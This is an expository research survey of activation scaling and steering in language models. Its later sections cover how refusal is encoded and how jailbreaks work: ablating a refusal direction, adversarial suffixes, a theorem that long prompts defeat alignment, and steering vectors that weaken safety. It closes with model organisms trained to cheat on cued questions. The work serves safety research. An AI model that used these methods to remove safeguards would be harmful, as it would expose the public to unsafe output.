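Anand and Getzen chose their neurons with a probe and gave all of them the same multiplier. Gradient descent can choose both the places and the multipliers. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) attach multipliers to many places in a model at once and train them while keeping the model's weights fixed. They want to find which places matter for a task. They argue that an intervention can show this only if it changes the model's answer, but concede that changing the answer isn't sufficient, because changes elsewhere in the model might work just as well.

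### One multiplier for each activation vector

The method scales whole vectors instead of single neurons. A vector h might be the output of one layer's MLP or attention at one token, or the residual stream after that layer. Each vector gets its own number α, and the intervention replaces h with

h′ = h (1 + βα)

The number β is the same everywhere and sets the strength and direction of the whole intervention. At 0 the model is unchanged, at 1 the intervention should favour the correct answer, and at −1 it should favour the wrong one. Multiplying an activation by ten, as in the sentiment attack, corresponds to βα = 9.

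Suppose a model continues the prompt "Rome is in" with "France" and the experimenters want "Italy". If the prompt has three tokens and they scale the MLP and attention outputs in all 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2, there are 3 × 12 × 2 = 72 multipliers to learn. Every α starts close to zero. Training runs the prompt with β = 1 and β = −1, scores both results, and moves each α in the direction that improves the score.

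Say that training settles on a single MLP output at the token "Rome", with α = 0.5. This output favours "Italy" over "France" by 2 logits, while the rest of the model favours "France" by 2.5:

| β | Factor on the MLP output | Lead of "Italy" over "France" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 |

Doubling the residual stream itself doesn't change the next layer's input, because layer normalization removes the vector's length. But it halves the relative weight of whatever later layers add at that token. A large multiplier at some layer can therefore mean that later layers were adding something unhelpful. After the last layer, a multiplier has practically no effect.

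### Three requirements

Stoehr and colleagues want an intervention to be effective, faithful and minimal, and they train on all three requirements together. Let c be the correct token and w the wrong one, and let f⁺ and f⁻ be the logits at β = 1 and β = −1. Effectiveness is

E = −average of [ max(0, f⁺(w) − f⁺(c) + m) + max(0, f⁻(c) − f⁻(w) + m) ]

The margin m is the lead, in logits, that the favoured token must have. E reaches its maximum of 0 when the correct token leads by at least m at β = 1 and the wrong token does at β = −1. In the Rome example, E is 0 if m is 0. If m is 1, E is −0.5, because "Italy" leads by only half a logit.

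Faithfulness means leaving other tokens alone. With p for the model's normal next-token probabilities, and p⁺ and p⁻ for those under the intervention,

F = −average of [ KL(p⁺ ‖ p) + KL(p⁻ ‖ p) ]

Minimality penalises the total size of the multipliers, which pushes most of them towards zero:

M = −(|α₁| + |α₂| + … + |αₙ|)

Training maximises E + λ_F·F + λ_M·M, where the two λ values set how much faithfulness and minimality count.

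The formula for faithfulness doesn't quite match its description. It compares the probabilities of all tokens, including the two answers, so it also penalises the flip that the first term rewards. Suppose the model gives "Italy" 60%, "France" 30% and everything else 10%, and an intervention swaps the first two and leaves the rest exactly as it was. The KL divergence is then

0.3 · ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.21

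even though no unrelated token has changed. A measure that left out the two answer tokens would separate side effects from the intended change.

### Scalars compared with steering vectors

The paper's baseline learns a steering vector wherever the main method learns a multiplier, with the same objective. The paper tests both on two synthetic tasks, using Pythia-1.4B and two sizes of GPT-2, none with more than 1.5 billion parameters. In the first task, the prompt misstates a country's capital, as in "The capital of Germany is Paris", then asks for the capital, and the model has to choose between "Berlin" and "Paris". In the second, the model has to complete "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to" with "Anne".

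On the smallest GPT-2, the researchers tried four values for each of λ_F, λ_M and m, and kept the results that no other result beat on both qualities being compared. Multipliers and steering vectors each produced about half of these results when the comparison was between effectiveness and faithfulness, but multipliers produced about 85% when it was between effectiveness and minimality. Steering vectors usually did better on the training prompts but lost much of their advantage on new ones, probably because they had many more parameters to fit.

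The minimality result depends partly on how the researchers count parameters. They count every parameter with an absolute value of at least 0.01, and a steering vector in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 parameters, while a multiplier has one. The threshold also differs in meaning between the methods, since 0.01 is 1% of a vector's length for a multiplier but an absolute amount for a steering vector. Counting the places that each method changes would be a fairer test of whether multipliers give a sparser map.

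The multipliers have a clearer advantage in interpretation. When the researchers trained steering vectors several times on the same prompt, the vectors pointed in different directions every time, although the places where they changed the activations' length most were more stable. We can learn little about the model from a direction that depends on the random initialization. The multipliers can't have this problem, because the direction comes from the model's own activations.

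The multipliers still depend on the training settings. More epochs, a larger margin or a weaker penalty all make them larger, so the size of an α means little by itself. To check the locations, the researchers compared their map for one capital-city prompt with activation patching results, and both highlighted important tokens such as "London". Using the patching scores as multipliers also flipped the answer, both on that prompt and on another about a different country, though the scores had not been trained for steering.

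Patching and scaling can therefore give matching results when used to find where a behaviour depends on a single model's activations. Unlike the toxicity experiments, this comparison does not involve a change made by training.

### Prompts of different lengths

A multiplier for "layer 9, third token" is useless if the relevant word comes fifth in the next prompt. For this reason Stoehr and colleagues also train a dynamic version, in which each layer learns a vector g and computes the multiplier from the activation vector itself:

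α = g · h / |h|

The multiplier is large wherever h points in the direction of g, whatever the token's position. In effect g is a probe that decides where to scale. For one intervention per layer in GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 19 tokens, the parameter counts are:

| Method | What it learns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed multipliers | One number per layer and token | 48 × 19 = 912 |
| Dynamic multipliers | One vector per layer | 48 × 1,600 = 76,800 |
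| Steering vectors | One vector per layer and token | 48 × 19 × 1,600 = 1,459,200 |

The dynamic version found the correct answer's token after it had moved, and worked best on the task it was trained on. When the researchers reworded the capital-city prompts without changing their length, both the dynamic multipliers and the steering vectors transferred better than the fixed multipliers. The steering vectors' result surprised them because those vectors are tied to token positions. Their explanation is that much of the steering happens at the last token, which keeps its position when the prompt length is unchanged.

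### Multiplying and adding

The difference between the two kinds of intervention shows up in the gradients. Let D be the lead of the correct token and let g now stand for the gradient of D with respect to h. For small changes at β = 1,

adding v changes D by g · v

scaling by 1 + α changes D by α (g · h)

A steering vector can point straight along g, but a multiplier can only scale the component h already has in that direction. If the cosine between h and g is 0.1, scaling has to change h by ten times as much as the best steering vector would for the same effect. If the cosine is 0, scaling has no first-order effect. A multiplier can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model has computed at that point, but it can't add something new as a steering vector can.

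This restriction makes successful scaling better evidence about the model, but only if there are few multipliers. Each scaled vector stays on its own line, but the residual stream is a sum of many such vectors, and scaling them by different amounts changes the sum's direction. An MLP layer in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 value vectors in a space of 768 dimensions. Choosing a multiplier freely for every neuron could make the layer produce almost any output, including outputs unrelated to the text.

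In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steer GPT-2 XL by adding a vector to its activations, without any training. They run the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtract one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and multiply the difference by a constant. They then add the result to the activations for a third prompt. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector for weddings raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. Experiments on refusal in chat models use similar vectors.

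Inserting a vector does not guarantee that the model will respond to it. In early tests on GPT-2 XL, about an hour of searching failed to find a vector that made the model write French. In the same tests, a random vector with the same magnitude as the anger vector changed the completions little.

Turner and colleagues also checked for side effects. The wedding vector lowered perplexity on sentences from wedding-related documents while preserving it on unrelated ones, and made almost no difference to the model's answers on 29,774 factual prompts. Changing the sentiment of film reviews had larger side effects. When they tried to make OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, continue positive IMDb reviews negatively, the share of negative continuations rose from 17.5% to 43.2%, but the perplexity of the text, measured with GPT-3, rose from 8.95 to 24.2. In Llama-3-8B, the share rose from 13.8% to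 26.8% and perplexity from 5.8 to 8.6.

An informal test from 2026 suggests that the smallest GPT-2 tolerates even less. A hobbyist wrote 40 pairs of frightening and calm situations, such as standing at the edge of a rooftop or of a meadow, and used the average difference in activations as a direction for fear. On ten pairs held back for testing, the direction separated the two kinds at every layer, with averages 1.5 to 1.9 standard deviations apart. Adding it at layer 7 worked much less well. At a strength of 5 the model drifted into a story of romantic betrayal, and it repeated "I was so confused" at 10 and "I was so angry" at 15. Subtracting the direction immediately made the text incoherent.

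This experiment tested one direction on one prompt, and the frightening scenes may have differed from the calm ones in ways other than fear. Still, it shows that a small model can represent a concept clearly and fall into loops when someone amplifies it.

Larger models give smoother results. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied repetitive text in 23 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. In each model they selected 20 to 61 MLP neurons associated with repetition. They scaled these neurons directly and, separately, amplified the part of the activations in a small subspace derived from them. Both interventions amplify existing activity, and both increased repetition in every model. At high strengths the effect levelled off or reversed in some cases, so the researchers' main measure is the slope near zero strength.

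They also compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B. The subspaces for repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) turned by 7.6 degrees on average under DPO and by 25 degrees under supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that reward-based training mostly "reweights" what the model already has. If so, multiplying activations would be a natural way to undo it. But DPO also changed behaviour much less, which may be why the subspaces turned less. On one measure of sycophancy, the models that DPO had trained to be more and less sycophantic scored 0.370 and 0.342, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 0.886 and 0.442. The controlled comparison also doesn't include PPO.

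### The sentiment attack by the same criteria

The tenfold scaling lowered the average sentiment score, so it worked in one direction. Stoehr and colleagues would also require the opposite intervention to have the opposite effect. But in their formula, reversing the sign of βα = 9 changes the factor from 10 to −8, which would switch on neurons that had been off. Multiplying the keys by 0.1 would better test whether the reviews become more positive.

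The attack is minimal in the number of neurons it changes, probably ten of GPT-2's 36,864, but less so in the size of the change. Ten neurons with α = 9 add up to 90 on the penalty M, about twice as much as 912 multipliers of 0.05 each. The two totals aren't strictly comparable, since one neuron contributes far less than a whole activation vector, but they show that an intervention on only a few neurons can still be large.

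Anand and Getzen didn't measure faithfulness. The formula above would need some adapting, because a change of sentiment involves hundreds of words instead of two. One could exclude all clearly positive and negative words and compare the relative probabilities of the rest before and after scaling. If the model was still as likely as before to choose "director" over "actor" at a given point in a review, the attack would have changed the tone without changing the subject.

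One could also use gradient descent to check the choice of neurons. This would mean learning a multiplier for every MLP neuron in the PPO model, with a strong penalty on the multipliers' total size, and seeing whether the ten neurons from the probe get the largest multipliers. The original GPT-2 would have to serve as a control, as with the scaling itself.

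## Refusal in chat models and the relation to jailbreaks

Anand and Getzen say they "jailbroke" their GPT-2. The word usually means getting a chat model to answer a request that its training taught it to refuse. Most jailbreaks are prompts. For example, a user might reword the request, put it in a story or add a string of odd characters. Changing the model's activations can have the same result without changing the prompt.

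Jailbreak prompts and activation scaling both work by changing the vectors that the later layers receive. A prompt can do this only indirectly, because the model still computes every activation from the tokens with its own weights, while scaling overrides that computation. A successful prompt therefore produces the unsafe answer through the model's normal computation, but a successful intervention may have put the model into a state that no prompt would produce.

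The sentiment and toxicity studies amplified neurons that promote the suppressed behaviour. With a chat model, experimenters can instead weaken the refusal that training added and see whether the suppressed behaviour returns by itself.

### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They defined each model's refusal direction as the difference between its average residual-stream vectors for harmful and harmless instructions.

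Normally the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a standard collection for testing jailbreaks. When the researchers removed the activations' component along the refusal direction, which amounts to scaling it by zero, the models refused much less often and gave unsafe answers. When the researchers added the direction on harmless instructions, the models refused those too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

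This is stronger evidence than the sentiment experiment, partly because the opposite intervention had the opposite effect. Arditi and colleagues also checked whether removing the direction damaged the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where refusal and truthful answers may overlap.

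A model can still refuse after its refusal direction is removed if its system prompt tells it to avoid harmful content. On a second benchmark, HarmBench, the attack success rate for Llama-2 7B without the refusal direction was 79.9%, but only 22.6% when the prompt included the developer's system prompt, which has such an instruction. Qwen 7B's system prompt does not, and the success rate was 74.8% without it and 79.2% with it. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the altered Llama model had lost its own tendency to refuse but could still follow a written instruction to do so.

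Both tests use the finished chat model, so they show what its refusals depend on but not how training produced them. The restored share can't show that either, because a model that hasn't yet learned to answer instructions has no comparable starting score.

### What an adversarial prompt does to the same signal

The refusal direction is a good place to look for what prompt jailbreaks and internal interventions might have in common. Arditi and colleagues used an adversarial string that made Qwen 1.8B Chat answer harmful requests when appended to them. They ran the model on 128 harmful requests in three versions: unchanged, with the adversarial string, and with a random string of the same length. They measured how closely the activations at the last token aligned with the refusal direction.

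The similarity was high for the unchanged requests and stayed high with random strings. With the adversarial string, it fell to about the level of harmless requests. The researchers traced part of the fall to the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the instruction, which contains the harmful content, but with the adversarial string they attended mostly to the string.

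The random strings show that adding text does not by itself weaken the signal. But the experiment covers only one small model and one string, and it shows only that the signal weakened when the jailbreak worked. One could test whether the weakening caused the jailbreak by restoring the refusal component, leaving the string in the prompt, and checking whether the model refuses again.

The result also seems to conflict with a 2023 finding by Zou and colleagues that adversarial strings hardly alter a model's representation of harmfulness. Both could be right if detecting harm and refusing are separate steps. Zhao and colleagues argued for this separation in 2025, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in multilingual models. They found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens just after it. A jailbroken model may therefore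 still represent a request as harmful but lack the signal that would make it refuse.

### Several directions with much the same effect

The method of Arditi and colleagues subtracts one average from another, which always gives one vector, so it could not have found two refusal directions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used gradient descent to search for directions that steadily raise the probability of refusal when added, prevent refusal when removed, and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

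They found whole cones of such directions. A cone consists of all the vectors

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular to one another and no λ is negative. Every direction inside the cone influences refusal, and some of the cones had five dimensions. The trained directions also did less damage. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the averaged direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing a trained one lowered it to 51.4. Across the models, the loss was 40% smaller on average.

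Perpendicular directions can still influence each other, because later layers may turn a change in one into a change in the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions where removing one leaves the others unaffected, and found several. They conclude that refusal depends on more than one mechanism.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether different reasons for refusing have different directions. They covered 11 categories, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions with missing information and tasks the model can't perform. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees), and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

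Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The manner of refusing differed, from citing a policy to asking for clarification. Geometry partly explains the similar effects. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5, pushing the activations by 10 along one also pushes them by 5 along the other, so a strong enough push along either would produce the effects of both. Pairs that are almost perpendicular need another explanation. Joad and colleagues found that many categories of refusal share a core of internal features, while other features are specific to one category.

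Removing a direction was more selective than adding one. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests, but they still declined 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A single direction can therefore be used to control refusal without being the whole mechanism. The toxicity experiments led to a similar conclusion about the seven neurons that Lee and colleagues scaled.

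### Why a long enough prompt should work

A theoretical result makes no reference to neurons or directions at all. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ writes badly behaved text and P₊ well-behaved text. The number α is the share of the bad source before anyone has entered a prompt, and alignment training makes it small. A prompt changes the shares, because it is evidence about which source is writing. Suppose that each sentence of a prompt is e^β times as likely to come from P₋ as from P₊. After n sentences,

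log odds of P₋ = log( α / (1 − α) ) + βn

The first term is a fixed negative number and the second grows with prompt length, so a long enough prompt makes P₋ the more likely source, no matter how small α was.

The theorem makes this precise. Let every text have a score from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and let γ be a negative number that P₋'s average score never exceeds. For any small ε, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

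(1/β) × ( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

If α is one in a million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, this comes to (13.8 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or 3.5 sentences. Making the behaviour another million times rarer adds only 2.8 sentences. Choosing the best of 100 answers, a common precaution, adds log(100)/5, or about 0.9 sentences.

The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The bad source has a share above zero.
- Text from P₋ remains distinguishable from text by P₊, sentence after sentence, however long it gets. (The proof still works if the difference shrinks slowly.)
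- P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt.

Softmax gives every text some probability, so the assumption that a behaviour is never quite impossible is easy to accept. The other two assumptions are more demanding. If developers train a model on typical jailbreak prompts followed by refusals, the well-behaved source will also give such prompts higher probability. The prompts then become weak evidence for P₋, β falls, and the prompt needed for the guarantee gets longer or the guarantee disappears. The theorem covers only the model, not a separate filter that reads the conversation. It also sets no limit on prompt length, whereas real systems do, and Wolf and colleagues point out that such limits could serve as a safeguard.

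They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, using agreeableness as the trait. Since nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in. Text sampled from this copy turned the chat model's behaviour negative after about three sentences, roughly as the formula predicts. The model's default safety instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

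In the same kind of test, β was about five times smaller for a model without alignment training. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. These two effects work against each other. For example, if training lowers α from one in a thousand to one in a billion but raises β from 1 to 5, the length at which the two sources are equally likely, log(1/α)/β, falls from 6.9 sentences to 4.1.

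The theorem assumes only that the behaviour still has a nonzero probability. It would apply equally whether the model suppresses the behaviour through one direction or through thousands of small shifts, so we can't tell from a successful prompt which mechanism training produced.

### Whether prompts and steering do the same thing

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put both kinds of influence into one equation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things, after showing it up to 128 examples of answers by a character with, for instance, narcissistic views. They also added a steering vector for the same character. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with Wolf and colleagues' α, their model of the results is

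log odds of answering in character = b + a·m + g·N^(1 − d)

Here b is the starting point, m is the strength of steering, and N is the number of examples. The constant d makes each example count for less than the one before. Steering changes the starting point, as if the character had been more common from the start, while examples add evidence.

Suppose b is −6, a is 2, g is 1 and d is 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples for an even chance of answering in character. With m = 1 it needs 16, and with m = 2 only 4. A moderate intervention can therefore make a weak prompt sufficient. The fitted equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out results over five characters. However, the equation describes averages over many questions and fails when steering is too strong. Some other models hardly responded to steering.

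A prompt and a steering vector can have the same effect on the odds without having the same effect inside the model. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, no prompt reproduces a steered state exactly. The proof relies mainly on the fact that there are only countably many prompts, each of which produces one point in a continuous space of activations. Shifting one of these points by a steering vector almost surely gives a point that no prompt produces, just as adding a random real number to 3 almost surely doesn't give a whole number.

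Experiments on three small chat models compared steered activations with those produced by prompts. An existing algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations succeeded on normal activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. The closest natural match to a steered state usually came from the original prompt, which the model refuses. In another test, filling the prompt with enough examples of harmful requests and answers stopped the model from refusing, but moved its activations further from the steered ones.

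This can be consistent with the finding that an adversarial string weakens the refusal direction, because two states can match on one component and differ on the other thousand or more. A prompt and an intervention might both lower the refusal signal but otherwise have little in common.

An exact match is a very strict requirement, though. Small changes in activations usually change the output only slightly, so a prompt that came close to a steered state would still be dangerous. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

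Their comparison of attack success rates is more useful in practice. Steering succeeded on 98% to 100% of harmful requests in six ordinary chat models, and a very simple text-only attack succeeded on 77% to nearly 100%. In a seventh model, which had gone through adversarial training on its internal activations, the text attack never succeeded, but steering succeeded on 91% of the requests. So success with steering doesn't imply that prompts will work, though both worked on the other six models. The researchers counted a reply as a success if it contained no typical refusal phrases, which overstates the danger when the reply is useless. By this count, one model failed to refuse 56% of the requests even without an attack. The text attack also requires control over how the model's reply begins, which a hosted service may not offer.

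### Steering vectors made for other purposes

People also use steering for ordinary purposes, such as making a model more open or less inclined to flatter. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects refusal. The study tested six chat models (Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5) with steering vectors for traits that have no obvious link to refusal, including self-awareness, sycophancy, hallucination and opposition to LGBTQ rights. It used requests from JailbreakBench, both unmodified and inside two simple, well-known jailbreak templates.

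A second language model judged every answer as safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible. Because of the last category, an intervention that merely breaks the model doesn't count as a successful attack.

On the plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. The paper's opening example, in which a self-awareness vector raises the rate from 4% to 42% in Qwen 14B, is far from typical. When steering was combined with a template, the changes were much larger, up to +57 points for some vectors and down to −50 for others. This would be expected if steering shifts the odds of success and a template adds to them. The success rate would then follow a curve that is flat near 0% and steep in the middle, so the same shift would have little effect on a model that refuses almost everything and a large effect once a template has moved the rate toward the middle.

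The meaning of a trait was a poor guide to its effect. Steering towards sycophancy made the models easier to jailbreak, which seems natural for a trait that involves going along with the user, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them harder to jailbreak. A better predictor was the angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction. Li and colleagues calculated how much each vector changed the attack success rate per unit of steering strength, then fitted a straight line to these changes against the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for:

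| Model | Slope of the line | R² | Average reduction in the effect after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 1.5 | 0.02 | 11% |
| Llama-2 7B | −36.5 | 0.87 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | −82.1 | 0.87 | 15% |
| Qwen 7B | −125.2 | 0.85 | 20% |
| Qwen 14B | −180.7 | 0.91 | 20% |
| Qwen 32B | −193.4 | 0.88 | 19% |

A vector that points slightly away from refusal (a cosine of −0.1) would raise the attack success rate by about 19 points per unit of strength in Qwen 32B and by less than 4 in Llama-2 7B. In Qwen 3B, the angle did not predict the change in attack success rate.

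The fits come from the template that showed the clearest effect, and from few vectors, about nine per model judging by the p-value reported for Qwen 3B. Li and colleagues also read the steeper slopes as a sign that larger models are more sensitive. That is possible, but cosine similarity ignores vector length, and a unit of strength is a bigger push if the vector is longer. The average effect under this template did not grow steadily with model size either. It was 20.6 points in Qwen 14B and 12.7 in Qwen 32B.

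To test whether the overlap with refusal causes the change, the researchers removed each steering vector's component along the refusal direction and repeated the experiment. The last column of the table shows the results, averaged over the plain requests and both templates. In the five larger models, the effect on the attack success rate shrank by 15% to 25%. The component along the refusal direction therefore produces only about a fifth of the effect, even though the angle with that direction accounts for at least 85% of the differences between vectors.

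The two figures are compatible because one is about prediction and the other is about cause. Suppose vectors that point away from the measured refusal direction also tend to point away from several other directions that influence refusal. The angle with the measured direction would then predict the total effect very well, but removing the component along that direction would leave most of the effect in place. Li and colleagues offer this explanation, citing Wollschläger and colleagues' cones, and add that later layers may rebuild the component that the repair removed. Yang and colleagues got a similar result when they patched GPT-2's toxic neurons.

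Steering also changed how often the Qwen models wrongly refused harmless requests. They did so less often with the self-awareness vector, which points away from refusal, and much more often with the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights. Some vectors seem to make the models more willing to answer whether or not the request is harmful.

Other groups have also found that steering can unintentionally weaken safety. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such findings. Korznikov and colleagues (2025) reported that even random vectors can weaken refusal, and Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that vectors meant to reduce needless refusals or enforce an output format made jailbreaks more successful. Cao and colleagues also derived a vector from a model fine-tuned to write insecure code. Steering another copy of the model with this vector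 led it to give harmful answers in all 16 categories of request they tested. The effect grew with steering strength until the text began to degenerate.

The result with random vectors raises the same doubt as the missing control in the sentiment experiment. If refusal is easily disturbed, some of the rise in attack success may have little to do with the trait a vector represents. But disturbance alone doesn't explain why some vectors made the models safer, or why the angle predicted which ones would.

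### Access and added risk

Steering and scaling need white-box access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, but hosted services normally withhold it. Arditi and colleagues' result therefore directly threatens the safeguards of open-weight models but is only indirect evidence about hosted ones. Mishra and colleagues recommend that safety tests report the two kinds of vulnerability separately.

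Even for open-weight models, one can argue that these interventions add little risk, because anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model. Fine-tuning on harmful examples removes safeguards with little loss of ability, and researchers knew this before anyone described the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues make the same argument about their own method, saying that it "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open models and doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing them.

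This argument seems right for a skilled and determined attacker, and it applies even more to activation scaling, which nobody in this literature has shown to be better than retraining at undoing safety training. But it leaves out how easy each attack is. Arditi and colleagues report that their method needs no training and no examples of harmful answers, and costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. More people can do that than can fine-tune a model. However, once one person retrains a model and publishes it, others can use it without retraining their own, so a cheaper method may not put many more unsafe models into circulation.

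The amount of harm also depends on what the models can do. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues judged the risk of misuse to be fairly low but expected it to grow as models improved. That concern applies to every way of removing safeguards from an open-weight model, including retraining.

The comparison with retraining doesn't cover cases where developers weaken safeguards by accident. In Li and colleagues' scenario, developers add a vector to make a model more open or more self-aware, and the model becomes easier to jailbreak with prompts it used to resist. This can also happen in a hosted service if the provider steers the model, and users could then benefit from the change without access to the activations.

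## Attempts to make suppression last

If PPO leaves a model's negative neurons in place, one remedy is to reward the model for changing them. Anand and Getzen tried this at the end of their project, using the ten vectors their probe identified. Other researchers have since changed what the model trains on, retrained it while suppressing the parts that a jailbreak exploits, or corrected its activations as it generates text.

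### A reward for moving ten weight vectors

Their original reward was the sentiment score minus the KL penalty. They added a bonus for distance:

r = sentiment score − λ₁ · KL penalty + λ₂ · ( |w₁ − w₁⁰| + … + |w₁₀ − w₁₀⁰| )

Each w is one of the ten negative vectors, and w⁰ is the same vector before PPO. Anand and Getzen set λ₂ to 10⁻⁴ after trying a few values, and gave the model the bonus at the end of each text, together with the sentiment score. The weights changed, but no setting changed them enough to remove the negative content while keeping the model's language stable. When λ₂ was too high, the model could no longer write normal text. Anand and Getzen still consider the approach good and recommend a finer search over λ₂. They give no sentiment or fluency figures for this model and didn't repeat the tenfold scaling on it.

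A finer search would probably not have helped. The argument for this is not in their paper, but it needs only the standard formula for policy gradients, the family of methods to which PPO belongs. PPO doesn't differentiate the reward. It treats the reward as a number attached to each text, and makes texts with high numbers more likely. Let D be the total distance that the ten vectors have moved. D depends on the weights and not on what the model has just written, so every text in a batch earns the same bonus, λ₂D. Leaving clipping aside, the bonus contributes on average

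Σ π(y) · λ₂D · ∇log π(y) = λ₂D · Σ ∇π(y) = λ₂D · ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible texts y, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The probabilities of all texts add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A bonus that every text receives therefore doesn't make PPO favor one text over another, and PPO's gradient doesn't reflect that moving these ten vectors would increase the bonus.

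In practice the contribution is only close to zero, because PPO clips its updates and estimates the average from a small batch. The bonus adds noise in proportion to λ₂D unless the algorithm subtracts it as part of the expected reward, and this noise affects every weight in the model. As the weights drift, D grows and so does the noise, which would fit the instability Anand and Getzen saw at high coefficients. At a coefficient of 10⁻⁴, the bonus is tiny compared with the sentiment score, which can change by nearly 1. If the ten vectors had moved by a total of 1, the bonus would be 0.0001.

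The same term would act directly on the weights if it were part of the loss. With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent would then push a vector by

ηλ₂ · (w − w⁰) / |w − w⁰|

which points away from the starting value and has the same length however far the vector has already moved. (At the starting value itself the direction is undefined, so the sentiment training has to move the vector first.) Anand and Getzen modified the trlx code to add their term. If the modified code put it in the loss, the derivation above doesn't apply, but the constant push could itself explain the instability.

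Distance is a poor measure of removal, even as a term in the loss. Setting a vector to zero moves it by its own length, and so does doubling it. Multiplying it by ten moves it nine times as far, so the bonus would be larger for amplifying the vector, which has the same effect as the attack, than for removing it. A penalty on how far each value vector points towards negativity would fit the goal better.

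The developers could also set the ten value vectors to zero, so that scaling those neurons would do nothing. But an attacker could run the probe again and scale the next ten neurons on the list. Yang and colleagues' results with toxicity suggest that much of what produces an unwanted behaviour lies outside any such list.

### Practising recovery from a bad start

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice of weights to the training algorithm and changes the situations in which the model is trained. It builds on a 2025 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A safety-trained model may therefore avoid starting a bad answer but still continue one that has already begun. The paper's method, PEARL, trains the model from points where a bad answer has already begun.

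They tested it on two model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. One cheats on multiple-choice questions. If the prompt contains a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher answered E, the model picks that option. The other was trained on insecure code and gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.

PEARL works as follows:

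1. Collect bad answers from the organism.
2. Cut each one off at a random point, up to 256 tokens in for the cheating model.
3. Let the model in training continue from there, and also let it answer the same prompts from the beginning.
4. Reward good continuations, and train only on the tokens the model has just written.

The algorithm is a version of GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several answers from the same starting point and compares them with one another:

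A = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose three of four continuations end in the right answer and earn 1, and the fourth ends in the planted one and earns −1. The average is 0.5, so the good continuations get an advantage of 0.58 and the bad one −1.73. If all four earn 1, there is nothing to learn from the group. With ordinary prompts this soon becomes the usual case, because the model has mostly stopped cheating, while half-finished cheating answers still lead it into mistakes. (The weight-distance bonus would cancel exactly under GRPO, since every answer in a group would receive it.)

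The exploit rate counts the questions that a model answers correctly without the cue, and gives the share on which the cue makes it switch to the planted answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the rate was 70.3% before treatment. Afterwards He and colleagues retrained the treated models, either on the original cheating examples or on unrelated maths and coding problems:

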